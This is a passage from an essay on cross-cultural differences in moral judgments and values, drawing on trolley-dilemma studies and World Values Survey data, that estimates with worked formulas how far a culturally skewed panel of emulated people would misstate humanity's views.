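In every country, people chose the sacrifice most often in Switch and least often in Footbridge. The death in Switch is a side effect of saving the five. In Footbridge it is the means of saving them, and the man making the choice has to push the victim himself. Loop falls in between because he doesn't touch anyone, but the rescue works only if the boxcar hits somebody.

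The gap between Switch and Loop was small, and national differences in it shrank among countries with more participants, which suggests they were mostly chance. The gap between Loop and Footbridge, however, varied more among the countries with the largest samples. Culture therefore seems to influence how people judge pushing someone to their death, though it does not change how they rank the three cases.

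Overall approval also varied considerably. Americans were much more willing to choose the sacrifice than people in China or Japan, as smaller studies had found. But Americans were among the most willing in the West, and the Chinese and Japanese among the least willing in Asia, so researchers who compared only those countries may have exaggerated the difference between East and West. An "East Asian" average can also hide differences within the region. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* cites a study in which Japanese people judged probabilities as Americans did, while Chinese people judged them differently. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high approval of sacrifice among a farming population in Nicaragua, so such approval is not limited to industrialized societies.

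Awad and colleagues suggest that part of the variation comes from how easily people can make new friends and leave old ones. Approval was higher in countries where this is easier, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 depending on the dilemma. Earlier experiments in the West had shown that people distrust someone who endorses the sacrifice. That distrust would do more harm where friends are hard to replace, so people there might learn not to express such views, or even not to hold them. The evidence is only a correlation, and Asian countries account for most of it. If the explanation is right, it may also apply to a panel whose members had only one another for company over centuries of subjective time. They might avoid unpopular conclusions for reasons unrelated to the arguments.

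These participants were even less typical than a national average suggests. Of the 20,000 or so who described themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. On average they were also fairly secular and left of centre. National differences therefore persisted among people who were alike in several other ways. A pool of young male graduates from every continent would probably still contain some of the world's moral variety, but it would leave out the views of women and older people.

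### Why a rate of approval is hard to interpret

If more people in one country than another would push the man off the bridge to save five others, people there may care more about saving lives, care less about the rule against killing, or simply be less reluctant to act. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, point out that the usual dilemmas can't separate these explanations. For example, people with psychopathic traits tend to approve of the sacrifice more often, and it seems unlikely that this is because they are unusually concerned about the five.

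One remedy is to add dilemmas in which action and inaction have the opposite effects. In a modified footbridge case, the man is already falling and a bystander could save him by grabbing his arm, but the five will then die. Someone who would neither push the man nor grab him is avoiding action, whereas someone who would grab him but not push him is following a norm of protecting him. Gawronski and Ng describe a model that uses four versions of each dilemma to estimate a person's concern for consequences, concern for norms and preference for inaction. They expect the same three factors to operate everywhere, with weights that can vary between cultures.

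Anyone trying to correct for a panel's national make-up would want to know why approval rates differ between countries. If Americans approved of more sacrifices only because they were readier to act, a panel of Americans might recommend bolder interventions without valuing lives any differently. The approval rates from 42 countries can't show whether that was the reason.

### Physical force in 45 countries

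Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, isolated the effect of physical force on moral judgements. They collected answers from 27,502 people in 45 countries. Participants read about a railway worker with a heavy backpack standing on a footbridge. In one version, a bystander named Joe pushes the worker off with a pole. In the other, Joe presses a switch that opens a trapdoor under the worker. The worker's death stops the trolley in both versions, so the main difference is whether Joe uses force. Participants rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). Bago and colleagues also wrote a matching pair of dilemmas about a speedboat.

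People in all three groups of countries in the study judged the act more harshly when it required physical force. The table shows the average drop in the rating. Unlike the strict samples, the wider samples include people who already knew dilemmas of this kind.

| Countries | Trolley, strict | Trolley, wider | Speedboat, strict | Speedboat, wider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eastern | 0.85 | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.74 |
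| Southern | 1.10 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Western | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

In the strict trolley sample, force appears to matter almost twice as much in the South as in the West. But the effect is largest in the East in the strict speedboat sample, and nearly equal across the three regions in the wider speedboat sample. These results don't reliably show where force matters most, though it clearly matters in all three regions.

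An earlier American experiment had found that people object especially strongly to sacrificing one person to save others when the act involves force and the victim's death is also the means of saving the others. Bago and colleagues found strong evidence of this combined effect in the West. In the East the evidence was inconclusive whether or not they included people who already knew such dilemmas, and in the South it was strong only when they included them. Their measure of evidence was the Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. A value of 1 favours neither, and the trolley dilemma produced 0.6 in the Eastern sample that excluded people who knew such dilemmas.

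That result doesn't show that the combined effect is absent in the East. Bago and colleagues excluded 80.6% of all participants from their main analysis, and more than half of all participants already knew such dilemmas. The exclusions left 323 Eastern and 2,971 Western participants for the trolley test. Eastern and Southern participants also failed the attention check in the pole and trapdoor experiment more than twice as often as Western participants, perhaps because the task was less familiar to them.

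### Many Labs 2

Richard Klein and colleagues ran Many Labs 2 to learn whether well-known findings would hold up in new laboratories. They repeated 28 studies with 15,305 participants at 125 sites in 36 countries, and about half of the original effects reappeared. When they compared WEIRD and less WEIRD sites in an exploratory analysis, the size of the effect differed reliably in only three studies. One concerned whether people associate wealth with the north or south of a city, another compared intuitive with rule-based reasoning, and the third concerned a moral judgement in which people tend to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful but not when it is helpful.

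Many Labs 2 also included trolley dilemmas. According to Awad and colleagues, people in 17 of 19 countries approved of the sacrifice more often in Switch than in Loop, though the difference was statistically significant in only 11. The two exceptions had small samples, and their results could easily be due to chance.

These results are compatible with large moral differences between countries, because the effect in such studies is the gap between two conditions. Suppose 90% of people in one country approve of the sacrifice in Switch and 60% approve in Footbridge, while in another country the figures are 70% and 40%. The effect is 30 percentage points in both countries, so a test of whether it varies would show no difference. Yet most people in the first country approve of pushing the man, and most in the second don't. That difference matters to a panel deciding whether pushing is permissible,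 though a psychologist studying how the mind distinguishes the two cases can ignore it.

### The critique of Many Labs 2

In *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024) argue that the project had little chance of finding cultural differences even where they exist. Their co-authors include Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, who introduced the WEIRD label, and one of the 28 original studies was Norenzayan's. Their critique still deserves attention because much of it rests on facts about the samples.

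Americans made up 39% of the participants. The sites elsewhere were mostly universities, whose students tend to be closer to Americans in outlook than their compatriots are. Measured by country, the average site's cultural distance from the United States was 0.055, less than Germany's 0.069. About 16% of participants had been born outside the country where they took part. The share was 61% at the site in the United Arab Emirates, but the analysis treated everyone there as culturally Emirati.

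Klein and colleagues scored each country on the five traits that WEIRD stands for, combined the scores and split the countries into two groups at the average. This grouped Chile with Germany and Sweden but not with Uruguay, and grouped South Africa with China and India. Henrich and colleagues had warned against such a scale in 2010.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also simulated projects like Many Labs 2 in which they knew how much culture mattered, because they had set it themselves. They made each effect shrink with cultural distance from the United States:

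Effect in a country = American effect × (1 − influence × the country's distance ÷ the greatest distance)

An influence of 0 means the effect is the same everywhere, and an influence of 1 means it disappears in the most distant country and is half its American size in a country half as distant. The team ran 1,000 simulations at each of three levels of influence, starting from an effect of typical size for social psychology. The two-way split detected the influence of culture in only 28% of simulations when that influence was set to 1, and in 4% when it was set to 0.5. Many Labs 2 found differences in 11% of its studies, between those two figures.

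The simulation is a good reason not to treat the original result as evidence that culture hardly matters, but it doesn't show that culture matters a lot. The simulated effects all weakened steadily with distance from the United States, and real ones may not. About half of the original findings had also failed to replicate, and we wouldn't expect an effect that doesn't exist to vary between countries.

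The critics then reanalysed the real data, replacing the two-way split with cultural distance and, in some versions, using participants' countries of birth. Estimated effects of culture grew slightly, but the conclusions of Many Labs 2 did not change substantially. In the version closest to the original analysis, four effects varied with culture instead of three. These still included the one about harmful side effects, and one of the trolley comparisons was new to the list. More elaborate versions found fewer differences or none, which the critics attribute to low statistical power. They may be right, but a better measure of culture can't supply data on people the project never recruited.

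Many Labs 2 is weak evidence either way on whether a narrow panel can safely deliberate on humanity's values. It gives some reassurance that students in Ohio and Germany respond alike in many experiments, but much less about the more than 700 million adults who, as Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out, have never been to school.

### Excessive wealth and everyday misdeeds

Few of these projects recruited people to match a country's population. Trager and Atari (2025) came closer in *The immorality of too much money* by selecting 4,351 people in 20 countries to match each country's mix of gender, age and education. Participants answered the question "Is it morally wrong to have too much money?" on a scale from 1 (not wrong at all) to 5 (extremely wrong).

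The average judgment of excessive wealth in every country fell between "not wrong at all" and "moderately wrong". Condemnation was strongest in Russia, Switzerland and Ireland and weakest in Peru, Argentina and Mexico. It tended to be stronger in richer and more equal countries, although the link weakened when the researchers accounted for similarities between related nations. People who cared more about equality condemned excessive wealth more. Opinions within each country varied widely.

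Here, too, people in different countries leaned in a similar direction to different degrees. But the question didn't define "too much", so a Swiss and a Peruvian respondent may have had very different amounts of wealth in mind. Some of the apparent disagreement could be about what counts as excess.

Kirkland, Van Lange and colleagues (2024), in *High economic inequality is linked to greater moralization*, asked students in 41 places to judge small wrongs, such as a boy leaving a thumbtack on a classmate's chair or a teenager ignoring her parents' curfew. Differences between countries accounted for about 13% of the variation in how harshly people judged, and nearly 20% for offences against authority, loyalty and purity. Most of the variation was among students in the same country, so two classmates' judgments could easily differ more than two national averages. Because all the participants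 were university students, the study could not measure how students differ from the rest of their societies.

### When agreement on principles is not enough

A panel from one part of the world would probably agree with most other people that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect, and that it is better to save more lives. But people who share these concerns can still weigh them differently, as with duty and justice in India and the United States. Two panels might both want to save more lives and to favour the young, yet disagree about whether a car that must hit either one child or two pensioners should spare the child, because one panel gives more weight to youth and the other to numbers.

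The choice of panel affects the result most when opinion is nearly even. A modest change in who was voting could change the outcome on Footbridge, which averaged 51% approval, while a vote on Switch, which averaged 81%, would probably go the same way in most countries.

None of these experiments directly measured the trade-offs a panel would need. The Moral Machine's preference scores also combine how many people hold a view with how firmly they hold it. A score of 0.49 for youth could mean that everyone spares the young about three times in four, or that half the players always spare them and the other half choose at random. A panel weighing an objection would want to know which of these is true.

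Researchers might be able to answer part of this with existing data. One of the 13 dilemmas in each Moral Machine session was entirely random, so about three million of the recorded choices could involve a tradeoff between people's ages and the number saved. They could use these choices to estimate how many old people would have to be saved before most players in each country would sacrifice a child.

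## Surveys of how far values differ between and within countries

Surveys of values have better samples than most large experiments on moral judgement, because pollsters try to match each country's population. They also cover subjects people argue about in ordinary life, such as divorce, religion and how to raise children. People answer survey questions in seconds, so their answers are not considered values and show only the views that deliberators from different places would start with.

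### The World Values Survey and cultural distance

The main source is the World Values Survey, whose first round began in 1981 and whose seventh ended in 2021. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) reports that the survey had by then covered 450,869 people in 105 countries. Interviewers ask, for example, whether divorce can be justified, whether obedience is an important quality in a child, and how often people attend religious services. The samples can miss some groups, such as indigenous peoples.

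Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, used the answers to measure how far apart any two countries are. They borrowed their method from genetics, where researchers compare how common each variant of a gene is in two populations. Muthukrishna and colleagues treat each survey question as a gene and each answer as a variant. For one question, the cultural distance between two groups is:

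Distance = (total difference − within-group difference) ÷ total difference

The total difference is the chance that two people drawn at random from both groups combined give different answers. The within-group difference is the chance that two people drawn at random from the same group give different answers.

Suppose a third of one group and two thirds of another, equally large group say yes to a question. Two people from the same group disagree with a probability of 2 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.444. Half of the combined group says yes, so two people from it disagree with a probability of 2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.5. The distance between the groups on this question is (0.5 − 0.444) ÷ 0.5, or 0.11. About 11% of the variation in answers lies between the groups, and the other 89% lies within them. The distance between two countries is the average of this figure over all the questions.

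Muthukrishna and colleagues applied this to 170,247 people in 80 countries, using the survey rounds from 2005 to 2014. They first merged answers that differed only in degree, so that "very important" and "rather important" became one answer. People in some countries use the ends of a scale more freely than people in others, and the team didn't want to mistake that habit for a difference in belief. But merging answers also means that two countries can look identical when people in one hold the shared view much more strongly.

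The results depend only modestly on which questions the team included. When the team dropped a random half of them, countries' distances from the United States typically changed by about 0.013. That is small compared with China's distance of 0.150, but half of Canada's.

### Distances from the United States

It is unclear how to convert the distances into percentages, because the article is inconsistent about how to calculate them. Its example gives 0.11 for the yes/no question above, as does the formula in AnthroTools' *cultFST*, software for the same purpose. But the article's printed formula for answers in categories divides by the number of groups minus one, which doubles the result to 0.22 when there are two groups. Under that formula, two groups that disagreed completely would score 2, although the article gives the maximum as 1.

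The formula may be misprinted. If the team used it as printed, every published distance is twice the share of variation that lies between the two countries, and India's 0.093 would mean about 5% instead of 9%. The order of the countries would be the same either way.

A share of variation is hard to picture, so the table also gives each distance as a gap between two groups on a yes/no question. If the groups are the same size and half of all their members answer yes, the gap is the square root of the share. In the example, one third of one group and two thirds of the other answer yes, so the gap is one third, the square root of 0.11. On more lopsided questions, the same share corresponds to a smaller gap.

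| Country | Distance from the US | Gap, if the distance is the share of variation | Gap, if the distance is twice the share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | 0.026 | 16 points | 11 points |
| India | 0.093 | 30 points | 22 points |
| Japan | 0.115 | 34 points | 24 points |
| Sweden | 0.115 | 34 points | 24 points |
| China | 0.150 | 39 points | 27 points |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 48 points | 34 points |

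These gaps are only illustrations, because each distance is an average over questions, and the countries may agree completely on some and hardly at all on others. But they show that a distance that looks small can correspond to a large difference in answers. Even on the more cautious conversion, Egypt's distance is equivalent to a question to which 33% of people in one country and 67% in the other say yes.

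The equivalent gap grows with the square root of the distance, which also explains a warning from Muthukrishna and colleagues that a distance of 0.6 is not twice as large as one of 0.3. For example, China's distance from the United States is nearly six times Canada's, but the equivalent gap is less than two and a half times as wide.

Countries that share the WEIRD label are not always close to one another. Sweden is as far from the United States as Japan is, Norway (0.124) is farther away than India, and Singapore (0.038) is closer than Britain (0.046). Two countries can also be equally far from the United States and still be far from each other. Sweden and Colombia are at similar distances from both the United States and China, but the distance between them is 0.261, more than between the United States and Egypt.

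One way to justify a narrow panel would be to show that its members are near the middle of the human range. Of the 78 other countries and territories that Muthukrishna and colleagues list, 61 are closer to the United States than to China, so a typical American panel would start out closer to most other countries on these questions than a typical Chinese panel would. This is only slightly reassuring for anyone who expects the first scans to happen in California, because the count gives Andorra the same weight as India, and a country can be closer to the United States than to China and still be far from the United States.

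Muthukrishna and colleagues lean towards seeing the United States as an outlier. Distance from the United States predicts many other psychological measures, including how individualist a country is, while distance from China predicts few of them. They also suggest that Western researchers may have chosen to measure whatever struck them as odd about other people. Chinese researchers might have focused instead on traits on which China stands out. The same doubt applies to the survey itself, since someone had to choose its questions.

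The team also compared regions within large countries and found an average distance between regions of 0.11 in India, 0.09 in the European Union, 0.05 in China and 0.01 in the United States. On average, two Indian regions are farther apart than India as a whole is from the United States. An organizer who recruited all of a panel's Indian members in Bangalore would miss much of this regional variety, while recruiting Americans from every state instead of one would add little of it. Americans still disagree with each other, but liberals and conservatives live in every region, so comparing regional answers mostly misses the differences between them.

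### Schooling and personal income

Panels could also be skewed within each country. *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries* (White and Muthukrishna, 2026) used survey answers from 268,992 people in 95 countries to compare the cultural distance of people of high and low social position. People with more schooling were culturally closer to the English-speaking countries and Western Europe. They were not significantly closer to China, Russia or India, so schooling does not seem to draw people towards powerful countries in general.

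LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) reports that highly educated people were significantly closer to the United States in 70% of the countries. Russians with a degree, for instance, were much closer to Americans than Russians with little education, who were very distant.

Neither income nor people's own sense of their social status showed the same pattern. This is surprising if one expects people to adopt Western values as they grow richer. Muthukrishna's explanation is that school systems around the world still carry traces of their Western origins and pass on values along with skills.

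The survey can't establish that schooling changes anyone's values, because people who already hold such values, or whose parents do, may stay in education longer. Some older evidence suggests that schooling can change them. Van Hiel, Van Assche and colleagues (2018), in *Can education change the world?*, describe a study that the psychologist Theodor Newcomb began in the 1930s at Bennington College in Vermont. Most of the students came from conservative families, but the college had a liberal atmosphere. Newcomb measured their attitudes every year until graduation and found that they gradually became more liberal. The shift lasted into their sixties and seventies. But Bennington was one unusual American college, and the finding may not apply elsewhere, such as at an engineering school in Lagos.

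Whether graduates learned their values at university or at home makes little difference to someone choosing a panel. Recruiting only graduates would make a panel's values more Western even if every country had its fair share of places. An English-language requirement or a test of philosophical competence would probably have a similar effect.

Choosing by wealth would skew the panel differently. Within a country, richer people's values were not reliably closer to Western ones, so a panel of wealthy Indians need not be more Western than Indians in general. But this finding may not hold for billionaires, who might be the only private customers for early scans, because a national sample of a few thousand people contains hardly any of them. Wealthy people also tend to have degrees, so selecting them would bring in some of the skew from schooling. And their values could be unusual in ways unrelated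 to the West, such as their views on taxation.

Comparing countries rather than individuals, Jackson and Medvedev found that national wealth was the strongest correlate of shared values, and that rich countries tended to resemble each other. A rich Nigerian may be no closer to Danish values than a poor Nigerian is. But if most people who bought scans lived in rich countries, the pool would still lean towards those countries' values.

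Van Hiel and colleagues found that individuals' schooling was more closely linked to liberalization values in more developed countries. These values favour freedom and self-expression over tradition, authority and security. The study used survey data from 139,991 people in 96 countries and measured national development by income, health and education. The estimated link, where 0 means none, was 0.39 in extremely developed countries, 0.30 in highly developed ones, 0.12 in less developed ones and 0.03 in the least developed, where it was not statistically significant.

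This is compatible with White and Muthukrishna's result, which allows for exceptions in 30% of countries. But it changes the likely mix of values on a panel of graduates. Graduates from the poorest countries might be about as liberal or traditional as their neighbours, while graduates from rich countries would be much more liberal than theirs. On these values, graduates from rich and poor countries would differ more than people with little schooling do.

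A worldwide panel of graduates would therefore lean Western, though its members would still differ in their values. White similarly stresses in York University's *Globally, higher education linked to ‘WEIRD’ cultural values, York-led study finds* (2026) that educated people around the world remain diverse. The panel's members might disagree often and mistake their disagreements for evidence that they were a fair cross-section of humanity.

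### Gaps that have widened since the 1980s

A narrow panel would matter less with every decade if countries' values were converging. Jackson and Medvedev tested whether they were, using answers from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part in the World Values Survey more than once. They took the 40 questions about values that interviewers asked in every round and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. For each question, they measured how far the countries' averages were spread out.

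The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most for seven, which concern obedience in children and whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion can be justified. From the first round to the last, the spread increased by 141% for homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for obedience.

Jackson and Medvedev use Australia and Pakistan as an example:

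| | First survey | Latest survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australians who named obedience as important in children | 39% | 18% |
| Pakistanis who named obedience as important in children | 32% | 49% |
| Australians' average rating of divorce (higher means more justifiable) | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Pakistanis' average rating of divorce | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Australians at first valued obedience slightly more than Pakistanis did, and the two countries then moved in opposite directions. The gap on divorce grew from 0.35 to 0.59, almost entirely because Australians changed their views. Jackson and Medvedev describe the early answers as not so different, which is fair for obedience, but the gap on divorce was already large.

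Much of the worldwide change followed the same pattern. People in Europe, Oceania and the Americas increasingly favoured individual freedom on these seven questions, while average answers in Asia and Africa were stable. Rich countries had become the farthest from the worldwide median, but the link between wealth and distance from the median held in Europe and not in Asia or Africa.

Wealth alone can't explain how values changed in Hong Kong and Canada. Output per person in both places rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. Acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

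The trend may have ended. The spread on the seven questions increased mostly during the first five rounds and then levelled off. Among 33 countries with data from each of the last three decades studied, values were more distinctive in the 2000s than in the 1990s, with no significant change after that. It would be a mistake to extrapolate the earlier increase to whenever emulation becomes possible.

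Neighbouring countries, meanwhile, became more alike. Geographic closeness was only weakly related to similarity in values in the first round (0.16, where 0 means no relation), but the figure rose to 0.35 by the seventh. Countries with similar religions also tended to have similar values, even after Jackson and Medvedev accounted for wealth and geography. A panel with members from ten European countries might therefore cover less of the world's variety in values than the number of countries suggests.

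*Worldwide divergence of values* relies on people's descriptions of their own beliefs, but some evidence suggests that gaps in behaviour are widening too. *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart* describes a study of Chinese census records on divorce, living alone and living with extended family. Researchers combined these into an index of collectivism, or how closely people's lives are tied to family and group. They expected collectivism to be higher in the rice-growing south than in the wheat-growing north, because growing rice had required neighbours to work together. The link between rice growing and collectivism was weak in 1990 and stronger by 2020, even though millions of people had left farming. The suggested explanation is that wealth gives people more choices, which they make according to the values they already have.

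These changes matter for emulation because a scanned person would begin with the values they held on the day of the scan. Australians' average rating of divorce rose by 0.29 between the first survey and the latest, nearly as much as the initial gap of 0.35 between Australians and Pakistanis. A panel that matched its country perfectly when scanned could have very different values from that country a generation later. The panel's views might also change, but there is no reason to expect them to change in the same way.

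### Why there is also broad agreement

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and rejected strong claims that culture determines values. This seems to conflict with the findings above. They used three datasets, each with a different measure of values: students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and World Values Survey samples from 62 countries.

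For most values, people differed more from others in their own country than countries differed from one another. People everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, competence and close relationships. Conformity values were the only ones on which people agreed with their compatriots and differed from foreigners in the way one would expect if a nation's culture were a shared set of meanings.

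Part of the apparent conflict disappears because two groups can have opposite majorities even when most of the variation is within them. In the example with one third and two thirds, 89% of the variation is within the groups, yet they would vote in opposite ways. All the distances that Muthukrishna and colleagues report from the United States and China are below 0.3, which they take as a sign that people across cultures have more in common than they have differences. A psychologist might reasonably find that encouraging, but it gives no reassurance to a panel that settles questions by majority.

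How much values appear to differ also depends on what a survey asks about. Fischer and Schwartz studied the priority people give to broad values, whereas the widest and fastest-growing gaps that Jackson and Medvedev found concern particular acts. A Pakistani and an Australian could both rate close relationships as extremely important, and the Pakistani might oppose divorce for that reason. The two studies have consistent findings on conformity, which was the exception to the consensus in the 2011 study by Fischer and Schwartz. Obedience in children, a closely related idea, is among the seven questions on which Jackson and Medvedev found that countries have moved furthest apart.

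Saucier, Kenner and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-cultural differences in a global "survey of world views"*, compared many more kinds of belief at once. They gave 8,883 people in 33 countries, nearly all of them students, questions taken from measures of almost 50 psychological variables. The largest differences concerned religion, family roles and living arrangements, everyday rules of behaviour, and ethnonationalism, the belief that a nation belongs to one ethnic group. Differences in general values, which cross-cultural researchers study most, were smaller. Differences in moral concerns such as harm and fairness were in between.

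Saucier and colleagues chose students partly to keep differences in schooling from distorting the comparison. Their results therefore show that people with similar education can still differ widely on religion and family, but not how much whole populations differ. The team also failed to recruit participants in Iran, Pakistan or Nigeria.

How researchers score the answers can also change how much countries appear to differ. *Why cultural distance can promote or impede group-beneficial outcomes* notes that cultural distance, like the intraclass correlation, measures the share of variation that lies between groups. Van Hiel and colleagues calculated an intraclass correlation of 0.46 for their liberalization values, meaning that nearly half of the variation was between countries. This is far more than even Egypt's distance from the United States would suggest.

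The figure of 46% is high partly because Van Hiel and colleagues combined several questions into one score, which cancels out some of the randomness in how a person answers any one of them. If someone misreads a question or is in a bad mood, the error counts as variation within the country, so single questions can make compatriots look more divided than they are. The team also used questions that earlier researchers had used to draw a cultural map of the world, and the most useful questions for such a map are those that separate countries well. The figure therefore describes one important set of values fairly, but it is a poor guide to values in general.

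Whether a panel's origins matter would therefore depend a good deal on its agenda. If it were listing things worth having, such as friendship, skill and some control over one's own life, people from most countries would probably recognize the list. They would disagree more about religion, sex, the authority of parents and the end of life. A civilization of emulated people might outgrow some of these disagreements, but not all of them. Views on suicide and euthanasia bear directly on whether an emulated person may delete themselves, and views on obedience bear on what a copy owes to the person it was copied from.

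Variation within countries is also a reason not to choose panel members by nationality alone. In the latest survey, 51% of Pakistanis did not name obedience as an important quality in a child. A panel's only Pakistani member, if chosen by lottery, would therefore have about an even chance of not holding the view that obedience is important, which is the view most Australians would need to hear defended. Organizers could avoid this by asking candidates about their beliefs before selecting them, but they would then have to decide which beliefs the panel should include.

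## How much a skewed panel would distort a conclusion

Simple arithmetic can show how far a panel's conclusions would be from humanity's if its members reported the views they arrived with. Nobody has assembled a panel of emulated people, so all the panel figures here are illustrative.

### The error with two groups

Suppose a panel consists of Westerners and other people, and its members are typical of the group they come from. Its average view on a question is:

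Panel average = (Western share of panel × Western average) + (other share of panel × other average)

Humanity's average has the same form, but with each group's share of the world's population. The two shares always add up to 1, so subtracting humanity's average from the panel's leaves:

Error = (Western share of panel − Western share of humanity) × (Western average − other average)

The error is zero if the panel has the right mix of the two groups or if the groups agree on average.

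Westerners supplied 96% of the samples in the leading American psychology journals but made up about 12% of the world's people. A panel that was 96% Western would misstate the world's average answer by 0.84 times the gap between Westerners and everyone else. The table applies this to answers that Jackson and Medvedev took from the World Values Survey. One country in each pair stands in for the West and the other for everyone else. The figures for divorce and homosexuality are average ratings from 0 to 1, where higher means more justifiable. The figures for responsibility are the shares of people who named it as an important quality in a child.

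| Question | "West" | "Everyone else" | Gap | Error of a 96-to-4 panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divorce | Australia, 0.74 | Pakistan, 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Homosexuality | Canada, 0.74 | Hong Kong, 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Responsibility in children | Canada, 0.47 | Hong Kong, 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Australia and Pakistan are an extreme pair. If all Westerners answered as Australians do and everyone else answered as Pakistanis do, humanity would rate divorce at 0.22 and the panel would rate it at 0.72, an error of 0.50. The real error would probably be smaller, because people outside the West also disagree with one another. If half of them rated divorce at 0.15 and half at 0.65, their average would be 0.40 and the panel's error would be 0.29.

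The gap on a question can also change within a generation. In 2000, 53% of Canadians and 19% of people in Hong Kong named responsibility as important, which would have given the same panel an error of 0.29. Jackson and Medvedev found that the gap had nearly closed by about 2020, mostly because people in Hong Kong had changed their minds.

An error of 0.04 is hardly worth worrying about on a panel of 100, because even 100 people chosen at random from all of humanity would typically miss the true figure by about 0.05 on an evenly split yes/no question. Balancing the panel matters much more for questions like divorce.

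The formula leaves out the error that arises when panel members are untypical of their own group. If the panel's Westerners were mostly graduates and rated divorce 0.05 higher than other Westerners do, that would add about 0.05 to the error.

### Meng's identity

Real selection is messier than a choice between two groups. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of a sample average, however the sample came about:

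Error = correlation × √((N − n) ÷ n) × spread

N is the size of the population and n is the size of the sample. The spread is the standard deviation of opinion in the whole population. The correlation is calculated across the whole population, between people's opinions and a variable that is 1 for those in the sample and 0 for everyone else. If people who accept divorce are more likely to join a panel, the correlation is positive and the panel overstates support for divorce.

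In a panel of 1,000 people from a world of 8 billion, the correlation between being on the panel and answering yes to a question might be only 0.0001. The error in standard deviations is that correlation multiplied by the square root of the number of people off the panel divided by the number on it. The square root is about 2,828, so the error is about 0.28 standard deviations. If humanity is evenly split on the question, the standard deviation is 0.5, so about 64% of the panel would say yes instead of 50%.

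The average of a random sample of n people typically misses the population's average by the standard deviation divided by √n. That error is 0.28 standard deviations when n is about 12. The panel's 1,000 members would therefore estimate humanity's average view no better than about 12 people chosen at random.

A correlation of 0.0001 is large for a panel this small. Even if all 1,000 members said yes to the evenly split question, the correlation would be only about 0.00035, because the panel is such a tiny part of humanity. A panel of 100 with the same 64% majority would have the same error but a correlation of about 0.00003, so the correlation is a poor way to compare panels of different sizes.

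A badly skewed panel can give a worse estimate of humanity's opinion than one random person. Suppose 74% of Westerners and 15% of other people would answer yes to a question, which works out to 22% of humanity. The 96-to-4 panel would report about 72%, an error of 50 points. Someone who asked a single random person and took the answer as 0% or 100% would be wrong by 34 points on average. Enlarging the panel without changing its mix would not reduce its error.

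Nobody can calculate the correlation from the panel alone, because it depends on how members differ from people who aren't on the panel. A statistician needs the true answer from another source, such as an election result. Using a large survey from 2016, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering the survey and planning to vote for Donald Trump. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million Americans, or 1% of eligible voters, would give an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

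*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) repeated the exercise for 2024. The pollsters had chosen respondents to match American adults on characteristics such as gender and race. Even so, samples of 85 to 4,222 people per state predicted Trump's share of the vote only as accurately as 12 to 22 randomly chosen people would have. California's 4,035 respondents were equivalent to about 13 randomly chosen people, and Wyoming's 88 to about 17. These figures include people who didn't vote, which accounts for part of the error, but Trump's supporters were also under-represented among confirmed voters.

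*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) used vaccination records to run a similar test on three surveys of American adults.

| Survey | Responses per round | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 | 4 points |

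In April, the Facebook survey was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people would have been. The Census Bureau weighted its sample by education, race and other characteristics, but its estimate was still 14 points off. The company behind the smallest survey recruited people by post from a list of addresses, and gave tablets and internet access to those who had none. That survey's margin of error included the true figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

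Panel organizers would therefore probably do better to spend money on people who are hard to reach than on more easy recruits or copies of existing members.

A known bias is easier to correct. Chooi adjusted the 2024 survey using the correlations from 2016, which cut the typical error in Trump's share from 13 points to 5. This worked because the bias was similar in both years. Organizers could likewise estimate a panel's bias by asking it questions from the World Values Survey and comparing its answers with those of whole populations. But they would have to assume that the same bias applied to questions no survey has covered, such as whether an emulated person may delete themselves.

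### Reweighting

Organizers could also correct a panel's mix afterwards by giving each member a weight equal to their group's share of humanity divided by its share of the panel. On a panel of 96 Westerners and 4 others, each Westerner would get a weight of 0.12 ÷ 0.96, or 0.125, and each of the others 0.88 ÷ 0.04, or 22, so one non-Western member would count as much as 176 Westerners.

This removes the error from the two-group formula, but makes the answer depend almost entirely on four people. In *Survey Sampling* (1965), the statistician Leslie Kish gave a standard way to measure the cost, which Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, write in terms of each group's shares:

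Effective size = number of members ÷ sum over groups of (population share² ÷ panel share)

For this panel, the sum is 0.12² ÷ 0.96 plus 0.88² ÷ 0.04, or about 19.4. The effective size is 100 ÷ 19.4, so the reweighted panel would carry about as much information as 5 people. The table shows the same calculation for other illustrative panels of 100.

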